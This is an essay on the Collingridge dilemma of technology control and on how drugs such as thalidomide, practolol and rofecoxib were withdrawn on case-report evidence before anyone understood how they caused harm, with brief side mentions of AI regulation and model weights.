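# Reversibility, product recall and the Collingridge dilemma for new technologies

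## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and how strict is it?

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change or drop a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, households and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher in the Technology Policy Unit of Aston University in England, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. It is now a standard reference in technology assessment, the study of what new technologies are likely to do to society. Writers on artificial intelligence use it too. For example, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue for regulating AI early.

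Collingridge also proposed a remedy for the dilemma, but it gets less attention than the problem. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work.

### The argument

Collingridge starts from two conditions. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has them or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology so as to avoid them. Each premise of the dilemma takes away one of these conditions:

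- **Information.** Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it.
- **Power.** Later, when the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

How strict the conclusion is depends on how one states the premises. Collingridge never set them out as a deductive argument, but the philosopher Marvin Croy did in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In his reconstruction, a technology is either at an early stage, when control is not possible because nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when control is not feasible because change is expensive, difficult and time-consuming. This argument is valid, but it is much stronger than the original. Collingridge wrote that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which allows for cases where control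 is merely difficult and some where people achieve it. On his wording, the dilemma describes a tendency, and the remaining questions are how strong that tendency is and what weakens it.

Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on resources or the changes in how people live. By 1980 the damage was well known, but the car had become very hard to change.

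People in 1908 had looked for harm from cars. Hansard (1906), the record of debates in the British Parliament, records the member for Knutsford asking what the government planned to do about the dust that motor cars raised on country roads in dry weather, which was harming farmers in Cheshire. The minister, John Burns, replied that local bodies there and elsewhere kept sending him resolutions about it. The dust was a real nuisance, and better road surfaces later dealt with much of it, but it gave no indication of what cars would do to city air.

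The power premise rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment. Investments, skills, habits and interests grow up around a technology, and other technologies come to rely on it, so changing one means changing many. Economists describe a related effect, increasing returns, in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Leaded petrol is a small example of entrenchment. The papers of the Oxford Lead Symposium include a statement from someone who agreed that people would be better off without lead from exhaust gases, but said that removing it would mean lower-octane petrol and engines with lower compression, which would bring further problems.

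### Three levels of reversal, and some terms

In the power premise, "change" can mean stopping new use of a technology, retrieving the copies already distributed, or undoing the effects already caused. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, shows the difference. Its German maker took it off the market in November 1961, which stopped new sales, but somebody still had to find the tablets in people's homes and hand them in or throw them away. No measure could undo the injuries. Eguiluz and colleagues put the number of babies born with severe physical abnormalities at over 10,000.

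The ordinary vocabulary of reversal mixes these levels up, so it helps to fix the terms, along with a few that apply to AI.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Ending the supply of a product | A drug company stops shipping a painkiller |
| Recall | Retrieving, repairing or disabling units that users already have | A carmaker calls in cars to replace their airbags |
| Completion rate | The share of recalled units that someone has repaired, returned or destroyed | Dealers fix 700,000 of a million recalled cars: 70% |
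| Phase-out | Ending the use of a technology over a set period, usually while a substitute comes in | Refiners replace leaded petrol with unleaded over several years |
| Rollback | Replacing the current version of software or a model with an earlier one | A company restores last week's version after a bad update |
| Unexplained technology | One that works reliably although no accepted theory says how it works or how it fails | General anaesthesia, which doctors have used since the 1840s without an agreed theory of how it removes consciousness |
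| Model weights | The numbers that an AI model learns in training, which together with its code are enough to run it | The several hundred billion numbers that make up DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model |
| Open-weight model | A model whose weights anyone may download | DeepSeek-R1 again, which its developer put online in January 2025 |
| Hosted model | A model that users reach over a network while its provider keeps the weights | GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through ChatGPT without releasing the weights |

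The power premise may well hold at one level and fail at another. A firm that can end sales in an afternoon may never get half its products back. The last level, undoing the harm, is trivial for a rash that clears up when exposure ends but hopeless for a birth defect.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought that most people who tried to escape the dilemma had attacked the information premise by seeking better forecasts. Their usual tool was Bayesian decision theory, in which a decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each choice, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the choice with the highest expected value, revising the probabilities as evidence comes in. Collingridge objected that the decision-maker does not have this list. A planner in 1908 could not have underestimated the probability of traffic smog, because no one had listed it as a possible outcome.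 He called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk, where the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities.

Collingridge applied Karl Popper's fallibilism to decisions. Popper held that no amount of evidence proves a scientific theory true, and that science advances when researchers expose their conjectures to tests that could show them false. Collingridge argued that nobody can justify a decision about a new technology in advance, so people should not wait for a justified one. They can rationally look for signs that they have decided wrongly and make sure they are able to correct the mistake.

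Hence the corrigible decision. A decision is corrigible when its mistakes come to light quickly and cheaply, and when the damage they do is small and people can repair it quickly and at little expense. (Researchers in AI safety use "corrigible" for an AI system that accepts correction from its operators. Collingridge's word applies to decisions, including decisions about things with no mind at all.)

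His criteria for telling such decisions from others are fairly concrete. Genus and Stirling collect them from his books:

- **Control cost** is what it costs to apply a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. Where nobody can estimate it beforehand, Collingridge advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since less money is then lost if the option has to go.
- **Insensitivity to error** means that the time needed to find and remedy a mistake is short, and that having made the mistake leaves the final payoff close to what the right choice would have given.
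- **Options** stay open when a society has several technologies for a purpose and does not rely on one. Many small units leave more room for manoeuvre than a few very large ones.
- **Scale** gives the warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge traced these through system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

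He added monitoring to these, which means continuing to check a decision's actual effects for errors as long as the technology is in use. A company can do some of this early by releasing a product to a few users first. Economists have a related idea called quasi-option value, the value of what one may learn by delaying an irreversible step.

Collingridge also described the hedging circle, a trap that makes inflexible choices look prudent. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build large power stations as a precaution. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast seem right. When the planners weigh the consequences of a wrong forecast, they consider only shortages, so another large station always looks safer than smaller plants or insulation.

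Collingridge treated three rules as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. He admitted that following any of them is usually expensive. Small power stations, for instance, give up economies of scale, so a large station is cheaper as long as it was the right thing to build.

### Is the remedy any use?

Croy's main objection is that nobody can estimate the cost of corrigibility early on, because it depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of an error while it lasts, and the time that correction takes, all of which are still unknown. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for measuring it. A developer who accepts Collingridge's advice still has to decide how much of the budget to spend on finding and fixing errors, and the advice gives no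 way to choose an amount. Croy finds it ironic that the cost of flexibility is hardest to measure in the early period, when flexibility should help most.

Croy makes a similar objection to keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite, so a rule to maximise options gives no basis for choosing between decisions. People want more *desirable* options, and identifying those requires the forecasts that Collingridge had given up on. Mistakes may also be trivial or rare. When a problem is urgent (one of his examples is the search for a cure for AIDS), a less flexible route that reaches a solution sooner can be better.

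In *Critical Decision Making* (1982), Collingridge argued that one can judge how flexible a system is without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that the surroundings determine whether flexibility is worth its cost. They seem to be answering different questions. Croy is right about how much to spend on flexibility, since nobody can say that insurance is worth the premium without some idea of the loss. Collingridge has the stronger case on which of two designs will be easier to correct, because lead time, unit size and capital cost are evident from the designs. A plant that takes ten years to build will be slower to replace than one that takes a year, whatever turns out to be wrong with it.

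Croy makes a comparison of this kind when he asks whether schools should develop expert systems, which make teaching decisions on their own, or decision support systems, which give teachers information and leave the decisions to them. He judges decision support more corrigible because a teacher can adapt to a situation that nobody planned for. He can judge this without forecasting what will go wrong. Croy would add, fairly, that it took decades of disappointing experience with automated teaching to show that the precaution was worth taking. His advice is milder than Collingridge's. When knowledge is scarce, he recommends developing a varied set of alternatives and making sure that some of them are corrigible.

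That milder version also helps with a worry raised by the philosophers Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt. Their paper *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) suspects that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. The criteria could well have that effect if used as a pass mark, since almost any technology does some harm that nobody can undo quickly, but they would not if used to rank alternatives. Collingridge's talk of choosing between systems fits the ranking better, though his later view that people ought to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps sounds a lot like a pass mark.

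A harder objection concerns who corrects mistakes. Collingridge took the idea of incrementalism from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In this approach, policy moves by small steps and the people it affects keep adjusting to one another. Collingridge wanted debate to include people who are usually left out of technological decisions, and he later wrote of interest groups that share power and each hold a veto. But, as Genus and Stirling observe, he never says how to determine in advance who counts as affected, or how such people could get their way against a powerful industry. A mistake that is easy to discover and cheap to correct can still persist for years if the party that decides whether to correct it would also bear the cost.

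Collingridge recognised this. He wrote about the unequal funding of experts, official secrecy, and the way one authority can dominate a field. His example of the last was Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established an erroneous limit for safe exposure. His criteria also arguably reduce the problem, because fewer people have a reason to defend a technology with little capital sunk in it. But the criteria don't settle who gets to decide whether to change or withdraw a technology.

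Genus and Stirling raise another difficulty. Some problems, above all climate change, seem to call for fast and sweeping change, whereas incrementalism calls for small steps. They suggest that small steps can add up to radical change, but concede that the tension remains. It may be weaker than it seems, because much of the need for sweeping change comes from large earlier commitments that are now hard to leave. Collingridge wanted people to avoid such commitments, but his advice comes too late for a society that has already made them.

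### Is the dilemma itself true?

Liebert and Schmidt find three assumptions in the Collingridge dilemma. The first is that a technology moves along a line from early to late, though they remark that Collingridge is not very specific about either stage. The second concerns knowledge, which Collingridge takes to mean factual predictions of consequences. The third, about power, is that politicians and regulators control technology from outside, much as an engineer adjusts a machine. Liebert and Schmidt doubt that any of these fits present-day research, which they call technoscience. Scientists now pursue practical purposes from the outset, so others can debate those purposes without waiting for consequences, and the researchers themselves help steer the technology.

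The point about researchers is good, but the one about purposes seems weaker, because a purpose is often a poor guide to harm. The makers of thalidomide wanted a sedative, and the oil and car companies that put lead in petrol wanted engines that did not knock. Both products did what their makers intended, and an early debate about purposes would probably have ended in approval for both. Such a debate would help more where the harm lies in the purpose itself, as with a weapon.

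Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, qualifies the information premise by saying that early on, the possible consequences are either not well known or known only to the people closely involved in the development. In the second case, the knowledge exists but hasn't been disclosed, so a duty to report might help where a forecast would not.

Early warnings are sometimes public, as with leaded petrol. Collingridge counts it among the things nobody could foresee in 1908, but it was introduced in the 1920s, through a separate decision with its own early stage. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that the poisoning would come on gradually. The United States chose leaded petrol anyway. Because Henderson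 foresaw the harm at that early stage, the information premise, taken literally, is false in this case.

Defenders of the dilemma can answer that we single out Henderson with hindsight. Other early warnings came to nothing. Around 2000, some physicists thought that new particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, but the colliders ran without incident. A regulator hears sound and unsound warnings together and has no way to tell at the time which are which. This is close to what Collingridge said, since his premise is about knowing enough *to justify* control, but it is a weaker claim than that nobody knew.

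The environmental lawyer Edward Parson makes the fullest case against a strict reading. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), he treats knowledge and control as two conditions that vary separately from case to case. If both are present together for long enough, people can manage a risk, and he thinks industrial democracies have done this often since the 1970s.

A new technology may cause harm in ways that are already understood. An unfamiliar engine still burns fuel and produces known gases and wastes, which chemists can track without understanding the engine. According to Parson, most of the big successes in environmental protection are of this kind. Knowledge of the risks was much poorer in civil aviation and nuclear power, because serious accidents are rare and have complex causes. But control was strong, with a limited number of sites or standard designs, competent operators,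 layers of redundant safety equipment and almost no political opposition to strict rules. As evidence, Parson cites the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which has a projected death toll of zero, and Chernobyl, which killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards and may kill about 4,000 more through cancer. He compares these with pollution from American coal-fired power stations, which killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He is more tentative about risks from scientific research, such as the recombinant DNA experiments of the early 1970s. Knowledge there was weaker still, but public funders and a small community of researchers could stop work while they considered the risks.

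Other risks have gone badly, and these look more like what Collingridge described. Problems arise when researchers discover that something already in wide use causes harm in a new way, as Molina and Rowland did in the 1970s with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer. They also arise when the harm depends mostly on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones and driving, and with what Parson calls weakly defined technologies. In these, one name covers many different activities, so a rule written for everything under that name covers too many activities or too few. Parson's examples include artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

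Some of these successes count less against the dilemma than they appear to. By Parson's own account, regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. This late control eventually worked, but he says it counts as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime. On nuclear power, Parson counts deaths, whereas Collingridge's criteria of scale concern how hard it is to change course, and a fleet of reactors can be very safe but also very hard to get out of. Parson allows that the research cases may show either good management or luck.

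His argument does establish that the two conditions are not necessarily linked. Croy reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which he describes as slipping between the horns of the dilemma. He notes that the effects of electric cars in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of cars in 1908, and that most technologies are somewhere in a middle ground where people can predict some things and still change some things. The strict version of the dilemma, on which control is always either impossible or infeasible, is therefore false. Parson agrees, but adds that he has rebutted only this extreme version. The dilemma still holds as a tendency, which is stronger for some technologies than for others.

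### What would count against it

The Collingridge dilemma is hard to refute because it describes a tendency rather than a law and because "early" and "late" are vague. If "late" means the point at which change turned out to be difficult, no case could contradict the dilemma. To test it, one has to define the timing independently, by when credible evidence of harm first appeared and how many people were using the technology by then. One can then measure how long it took to end new use, what share of the units were returned, and how much irreversible harm remained.

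If the information premise is right, the people able to change a technology while change was still easy had no evidence good enough to act on. Refuting it would take a regular pattern of specific, well-supported warnings, not just one like Henderson's. The problem would then be who heard the warnings and what they stood to lose by heeding them.

If the power premise is right, removing a technology gets slower and more expensive as users, sunk capital and dependent technologies accumulate. Products that millions of people used but that disappeared within weeks, at modest cost, would be evidence against it, at least for stopping new use. Collingridge's remedy also implies that, among technologies that are about equally widespread, those with low fixed costs, short lead times and ready substitutes should be faster to remove. If they are not, his criteria are not useful, whether or not the dilemma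 holds.

How strict the dilemma is also depends on how much anyone needs to know. Collingridge's first condition requires only knowledge that a technology does harm. Parson requires more, including knowledge of the causal mechanism, and the controversies he describes were slow partly because the mechanism was new and disputed. The two accounts differ over products that plainly injure people for reasons nobody understands. If regulators and firms have generally waited for an explanation before removing such products, useful knowledge comes late and the dilemma is strict. But if they have often acted on the number of people injured, useful knowledge comes sooner, and the dilemma is less strict than Parson's hard cases suggest, even for technologies whose harms remain unexplained.

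## How were harmful drugs withdrawn before anyone could explain the harm?

Companies and regulators withdrew most harmful drugs based on doctors' reports. A doctor saw a patient develop an unusual illness, suspected a drug, and wrote to a journal, the manufacturer or a regulator. After enough reports, the company or regulator ended sales, often without knowing how the drug caused harm. This usually took years, and some of the decisions were mistakes.

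### The evidence behind 462 withdrawals

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), of the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, carried out the largest study of the subject, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases for medicines withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected adverse reactions. They found 644 products and kept 462, excluding mainly herbal and over-the-counter remedies and drugs that firms had dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each drug, they looked up the launch year, the first published report of the reaction, the first withdrawal in any country, and the best evidence available before that withdrawal.

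| Best evidence before the first withdrawal | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews of many studies | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 5.8% |
| Non-randomised comparisons, such as cohort studies | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports and similar evidence | 330 | 71.4% |
| Mechanism-based reasoning | 56 | 12.1% |

A case report is a doctor's account of what happened to one patient or a few. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the reaction occurs or strictly prove that the drug caused it.

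The last row counts only drugs for which mechanism-based reasoning was the best evidence of harm, because the scale ranks such reasoning lowest and the researchers recorded only the highest level each drug reached. A drug whose toxicity chemists understood perfectly would still count under case reports if a doctor had published one. The share of drugs with a known mechanism could therefore be higher than 12%. For the other 88%, there was clinical evidence to act on, most of it weak. The researchers coded the evidence that existed, which may not be the evidence that persuaded the regulator.

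Evidence stronger than case reports has become more common. Case reports were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, though the last group has only 26 drugs.

The median drug was on sale for eight years before anyone published a report of the harmful reaction, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were four years and three years. The time to a first report has shortened over the decades, apparently because doctors got quicker at noticing harm, but companies and regulators have not become consistently quicker at withdrawing drugs after a report.

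Even the three-year figure may understate the delay. The search ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could appear in the data only if it was withdrawn within nine years. The data miss any later withdrawals, so delays for recent drugs look shorter than they will turn out to be.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 500,000 people take a drug each year and that it causes one extra injury per 5,000 user-years (a user-year is one person taking the drug for one year). That makes 100 injuries a year. A six-year delay between the first report and withdrawal would result in 600 injuries, and a three-year delay in 300. Eight years on sale before the first report would add 800. These totals assume that patients who stop taking the drug suffer no such injuries. If they would instead switch to a drug that causes one injury per 10,000 user-years, each year of delay would add only 50 injuries, and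 the totals of 600 and 300 would fall to 300 and 150.

*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs for which a regulator or company had given deaths as a reason for withdrawal. Case reports were the evidence for 79 of them (83%). Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 38 stayed for more than two years, and the delay did not shorten over six decades. Withdrawal was slowest after deaths from overdose, taking 13 years on average, compared with four years after deaths at normal doses, perhaps because regulators tended to blame patients for overdoses.

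### Withdrawn where?

All these delays end at the first withdrawal in any country. Only 43 of the 462 drugs (9.3%) left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in only one country. Metamizole, a painkiller that can destroy white blood cells, is an extreme case. The first recorded death from it was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries never stopped selling it.

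Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019), in *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, compared drug withdrawals with governments' lists of the medicines their populations most need. Of 137 national lists, 136 included at least one drug that another country had withdrawn. Thioridazine, an antipsychotic that disturbs the heart's rhythm, was on 39 lists although it was withdrawn worldwide in 2005. Some withdrawn drugs probably stay listed through neglect, since lists go out of date, and a listed drug may not be in use. But countries can also disagree about a drug for good reasons. Bangladesh banned the antibiotic neomycin in 1982, for example, and the 105 countries that still list it may well be right to do so.

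The newest figures cover only the United States. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) count 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers discontinued 88, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew 78. At least 25 of the 166 are still sold somewhere in the European Union. Bindel and Seifert did not grade the evidence behind each removal, so their list does not show whether case reports still matter as much as they once did.

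### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide in October 1957 as an over-the-counter sleeping pill. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) recounts that rats and mice tolerated very high doses and that the company promoted the drug as unusually safe.

In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently connected thalidomide with babies born with shortened or missing limbs. Most obstetricians never see a case of this malformation, so even a small cluster was alarming. Lenz had asked the mothers what they took during pregnancy. Their answers were enough for him to warn Grünenthal in mid-November, although he could not explain how a sedative could stop an arm from growing. The company stopped German sales less than two weeks later.

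Explaining the harm took another half-century. For years the leading idea was that thalidomide stopped blood vessels from growing into the developing limb. *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4* describes a 2010 finding that the drug binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. In 2018, Donovan, An and colleagues showed in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* that the drug makes cells destroy SALL4, a protein that embryos need for normal development. A second group independently reached the same result that year. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar malformations.

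If anyone had insisted on an explanation of thalidomide's harm in 1961, the obvious experiments, on mice, would have misled them. According to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*, mice showed none of the typical malformations at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas 0.5 milligrams per kilogram is enough to harm a human embryo. The mouse versions of the proteins cereblon and SALL4 differ slightly from the human ones, and the drug does not trigger the destruction of SALL4 in mice as it does in humans. A careful laboratory could therefore have studied mice for years without seeing the malformations it was trying to explain.

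### Practolol

Practolol was a heart drug that the British company ICI sold as Eraldin from about 1970. By then, Britain had responded to thalidomide by setting up a drug regulator, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, and a scheme for doctors to report suspected reactions on yellow cards.

According to Hansard, the committee learned of possible skin and eye disorders in June 1974. ICI warned doctors and pharmacists in July and again in October. In December, a letter in *The Lancet* described a new reaction, sclerosing peritonitis, in which the membranes around the bowel thicken and stick together. The committee wrote to all doctors in January 1975. *Adverse reactions and the community* (Teeling Smith, 1982), a paper from a research office founded by the drug industry, dates the restriction to hospitals to July 1975 and the withdrawal of all oral forms to September 1976. Other accounts date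 the end of ordinary use to December 1975.

In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006) blame a British culture of "reluctant regulation", in which officials trusted in the benefits of new drugs and wanted certainty before withdrawing one. This may describe the officials fairly, but whichever date is used, the withdrawal came within about two years and three months of the committee's first warning, which was quick compared with the 462 withdrawals.

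Practolol still seriously harmed some patients. By February 1981 the committee had received about 2,450 reports of suspected reactions, 40 of them referring to deaths, though the minister who gave Parliament these figures advised caution about what they proved (Hansard, 1981). Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described 27 patients with damaged eyes. Their symptoms improved when they stopped taking the drug, but most continued to produce too few tears, and three had lost much of their sight.

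Some of the harm began only after sales of practolol ended. Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, reviewed the yellow cards for all 201 reported cases of peritonitis. The illness started on average about four years after the patient first took the drug, and in the slowest case 606 weeks (more than eleven and a half years) after. With a delay that long, even someone who began taking it in 1970 would have fallen ill around 1981, years after sales ended.

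Practolol was withdrawn before anyone could explain how it caused harm, and the mechanism remains unsettled. One theory was that the body turned practolol into a breakdown product and then made antibodies against it. Researchers tried to confirm this with the people who had developed the antibody test, but found no such antibodies in any patient's blood. They thought the drug itself was a more likely cause than anything the body made from it, but that was also conjecture.

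### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was an arthritis painkiller that spared the stomach. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but case reports were almost useless for discovering this. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, so doctors had no particular reason to suspect the painkiller when a patient had one.

Randomised trials were needed to find the harm caused by the painkiller rofecoxib. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found roughly five times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made rofecoxib, attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Four years later, a trial in about 2,600 people compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result. There were 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78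 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004.

These rates show why practising doctors missed the effect. A doctor with 20 patients on rofecoxib would expect two events every seven years, one of which would have happened anyway. Seeing the difference required counting events in two large groups.

About 80 million people had taken the drug by then, including about 20 million Americans, so even a small risk meant many injuries. Charles and colleagues cite an estimate of about 30,000 excess deaths in the United States from rofecoxib's whole class of painkillers. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that rofecoxib alone caused between 88,000 and 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease. Both figures are extrapolations from trials and health records, and nobody can identify the individual victims.

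With rofecoxib, a plausible explanation of the harm came five years before the withdrawal. In 1999, pharmacologists suggested that drugs of this type suppress a substance that keeps blood from clotting but leave alone one that promotes it. This didn't settle the matter, because a rival explanation implied that the drug was harmless, and it took a better comparison to settle it.

### Diethylstilbestrol

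From the 1940s, doctors gave diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with cancer of the vagina, mostly of a type that doctors rarely saw at that age. Seven of the eight women's mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers of healthy women born at about the same time. Later that year, the FDA told doctors not to give the drug to pregnant women, but it stayed on the market for other uses, such as treating prostate cancer.

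This was a very fast response to a signal, but it did nothing for the several million Americans already exposed in the womb over some three decades. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer, and many more had trouble conceiving or carrying a pregnancy. Doctors could reduce the damage by examining them regularly and treating some tumours early, but they could not reverse it.

The cancers took 15 to 22 years to appear. If the drug in the earlier example had a latency of 15 years, it would have caused 1,500 injuries before any doctor could report one, however quickly regulators acted.

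A large placebo-controlled trial in Chicago had already found in 1953 that diethylstilbestrol did not prevent miscarriages, but doctors went on prescribing it for another 18 years. If they had stopped then because it didn't work, they would have prevented most of the later injuries, even though they did not yet know it was harmful.

### Mistaken and reversed withdrawals

Withdrawing drugs on weak evidence sometimes means acting on a false alarm. Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy, combined the antihistamine doxylamine with vitamin B6. Tens of millions of women had taken it by the time parents of children with birth defects began to sue. Although the FDA had not asked it to, the manufacturer stopped selling the drug in 1983, citing the cost of litigation and insurance.

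Even when Bendectin left the market, most of the evidence suggested that it did not cause birth defects, and later studies found no link. Birth defects did not become rarer in the United States after the withdrawal, but hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose. The same drug combination returned under a new name in 2013, after American women had gone without it for 30 years.

Some children of any drug's users will have birth defects that the drug did not cause. If a quarter of pregnant women take a pill, about a quarter of the mothers whose babies have unrelated defects will also have taken it, which is enough to produce thousands of sincere but mistaken case reports. Thalidomide was different because the malformation it caused was so rare that coincidence could not account for the cases.

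A false alarm can also be hard to discover, because a drug that nobody takes produces no new evidence. Canadian doctors kept prescribing a version of Bendectin throughout, which gave researchers more users to study. The inconsistency between countries that Onakpoya and colleagues deplore therefore has some value when the first country to withdraw a drug was wrong to do so.

Natalizumab, an infusion for multiple sclerosis, returned to the market even though the harm that led to its suspension was real. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because two trial patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. A third case was soon found. Researchers then checked more than 3,000 people who had received the drug in trials, found no further confirmed cases, and put the risk at about one in 1,000 over a year and a half. Many patients wanted the drug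 back because it worked better for them than the alternatives. The FDA allowed it to return in 2006, but only through registered doctors and infusion centres that monitor every patient.

The infection comes from a virus that many people carry harmlessly. Natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they would normally control the virus. Because doctors know this, they can now test patients for antibodies to the virus and estimate who is most at risk. Thalidomide also returned and is now a standard cancer treatment, with strict precautions to keep it away from pregnant women. Those precautions required knowing whom the drug harmed, but not how it harmed them.

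Restrictions of this kind are much more common than withdrawals. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* reports that a third of the alerts it examined led to limits on a drug's use, while roughly 5% to 7% of drugs subject to an alert are withdrawn.

### Why a signal was enough

To decide whether to withdraw a drug, a regulator has to judge whether patients would be better off without it. That requires some idea of how much harm and good the drug does, and what patients would take instead. The regulator can assess all of these without knowing how the drug causes the harm.

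Doctors can find evidence that a drug causes an illness without knowing the mechanism. They can check whether the illness follows the drug, recedes when the patient stops taking it, and returns if the patient starts again. They can also look for an illness that is almost unknown among people who have not taken the drug, or compare users with similar non-users. Withdrawing the drug provides further evidence, because an illness it causes should then become less common. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) describes an epidemic of high blood pressure in the lungs that began in the 1960s among users of aminorex, a slimming pill, and ended after the pill left the market. Withdrawal can also expose a mistaken decision, as Collingridge wanted decisions to do. Birth defects did not decline after Bendectin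 was withdrawn, which suggests that the drug had not been causing them.

Parson's standard of knowledge, which includes the causal mechanism, is therefore too demanding for deciding whether to withdraw a drug. But knowing the mechanism can help identify related drugs that are also dangerous, which a signal of harm from one drug cannot do. Fenfluramine, another slimming pill, was withdrawn worldwide in 1997 after doctors linked it to damaged heart valves. The body converts both fenfluramine and benfluorex, a French drug for overweight diabetics, into the same substance, and by about 2000 pharmacologists had found how that substance harms the valves. Benfluorex nevertheless stayed on sale until 2009, while those who waited for separate evidence against it ignored the explanation they already had. By then, France had had an epidemic of valve damage from the drug, with at least 1,300 deaths.

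Acting on a signal also worked because the supply of prescription drugs is controlled. A drug needs a licence, comes from one or a few manufacturers, and passes through pharmacies, so a handful of organisations can end nearly all new sales.

Drugs also get used up, so retrieval, the second level of reversal, hardly matters. A patient who stops taking tablets usually clears the drug from the body within days or weeks, and the leftover stock in bathroom cabinets is small and soon expires. A faulty hip implant, by contrast, stays in the patient until a surgeon takes it out. Clearing the drug does nothing for injuries that have already occurred or, as with practolol, are still developing.

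Patients can also generally take something else. Bindel and Seifert note that where a common condition has many treatments, even a rare serious reaction can make one drug dispensable, whereas doctors accept more danger from a drug for a deadly disease with few alternatives. Their list includes 13 painkillers and anti-inflammatories of one broad class but relatively few cancer drugs, though they caution that the numbers also reflect how many drugs of each type companies sold and how many people took them. Natalizumab still fits the pattern, and phenobarbital, a sedative that also controls epilepsy, probably does too. The first death from phenobarbital was reported in 1929, and Sweden was the first country to withdraw it, in 1985.

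These withdrawals count against a strict power premise, at least for stopping new use. Rofecoxib had tens of millions of users and earned Merck about $2.5 billion a year, yet the company could end sales at once because no other technology depended on the drug and patients could switch to another painkiller. The information premise fits these cases better, because useful knowledge of the harm typically arrived years after launch and sometimes a generation later, even though it did not require a theory.

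### The harms that nobody noticed

The withdrawal studies have a selection problem because they include a drug only if somebody noticed a harm and acted on it. They omit drugs that injure people without arousing suspicion, as well as drugs that doctors suspect but nobody has withdrawn. Onakpoya and colleagues note that fewer than 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. They take this as a sign that regulators keep most harmful drugs off the market, but it is equally consistent with regulators missing many of them.

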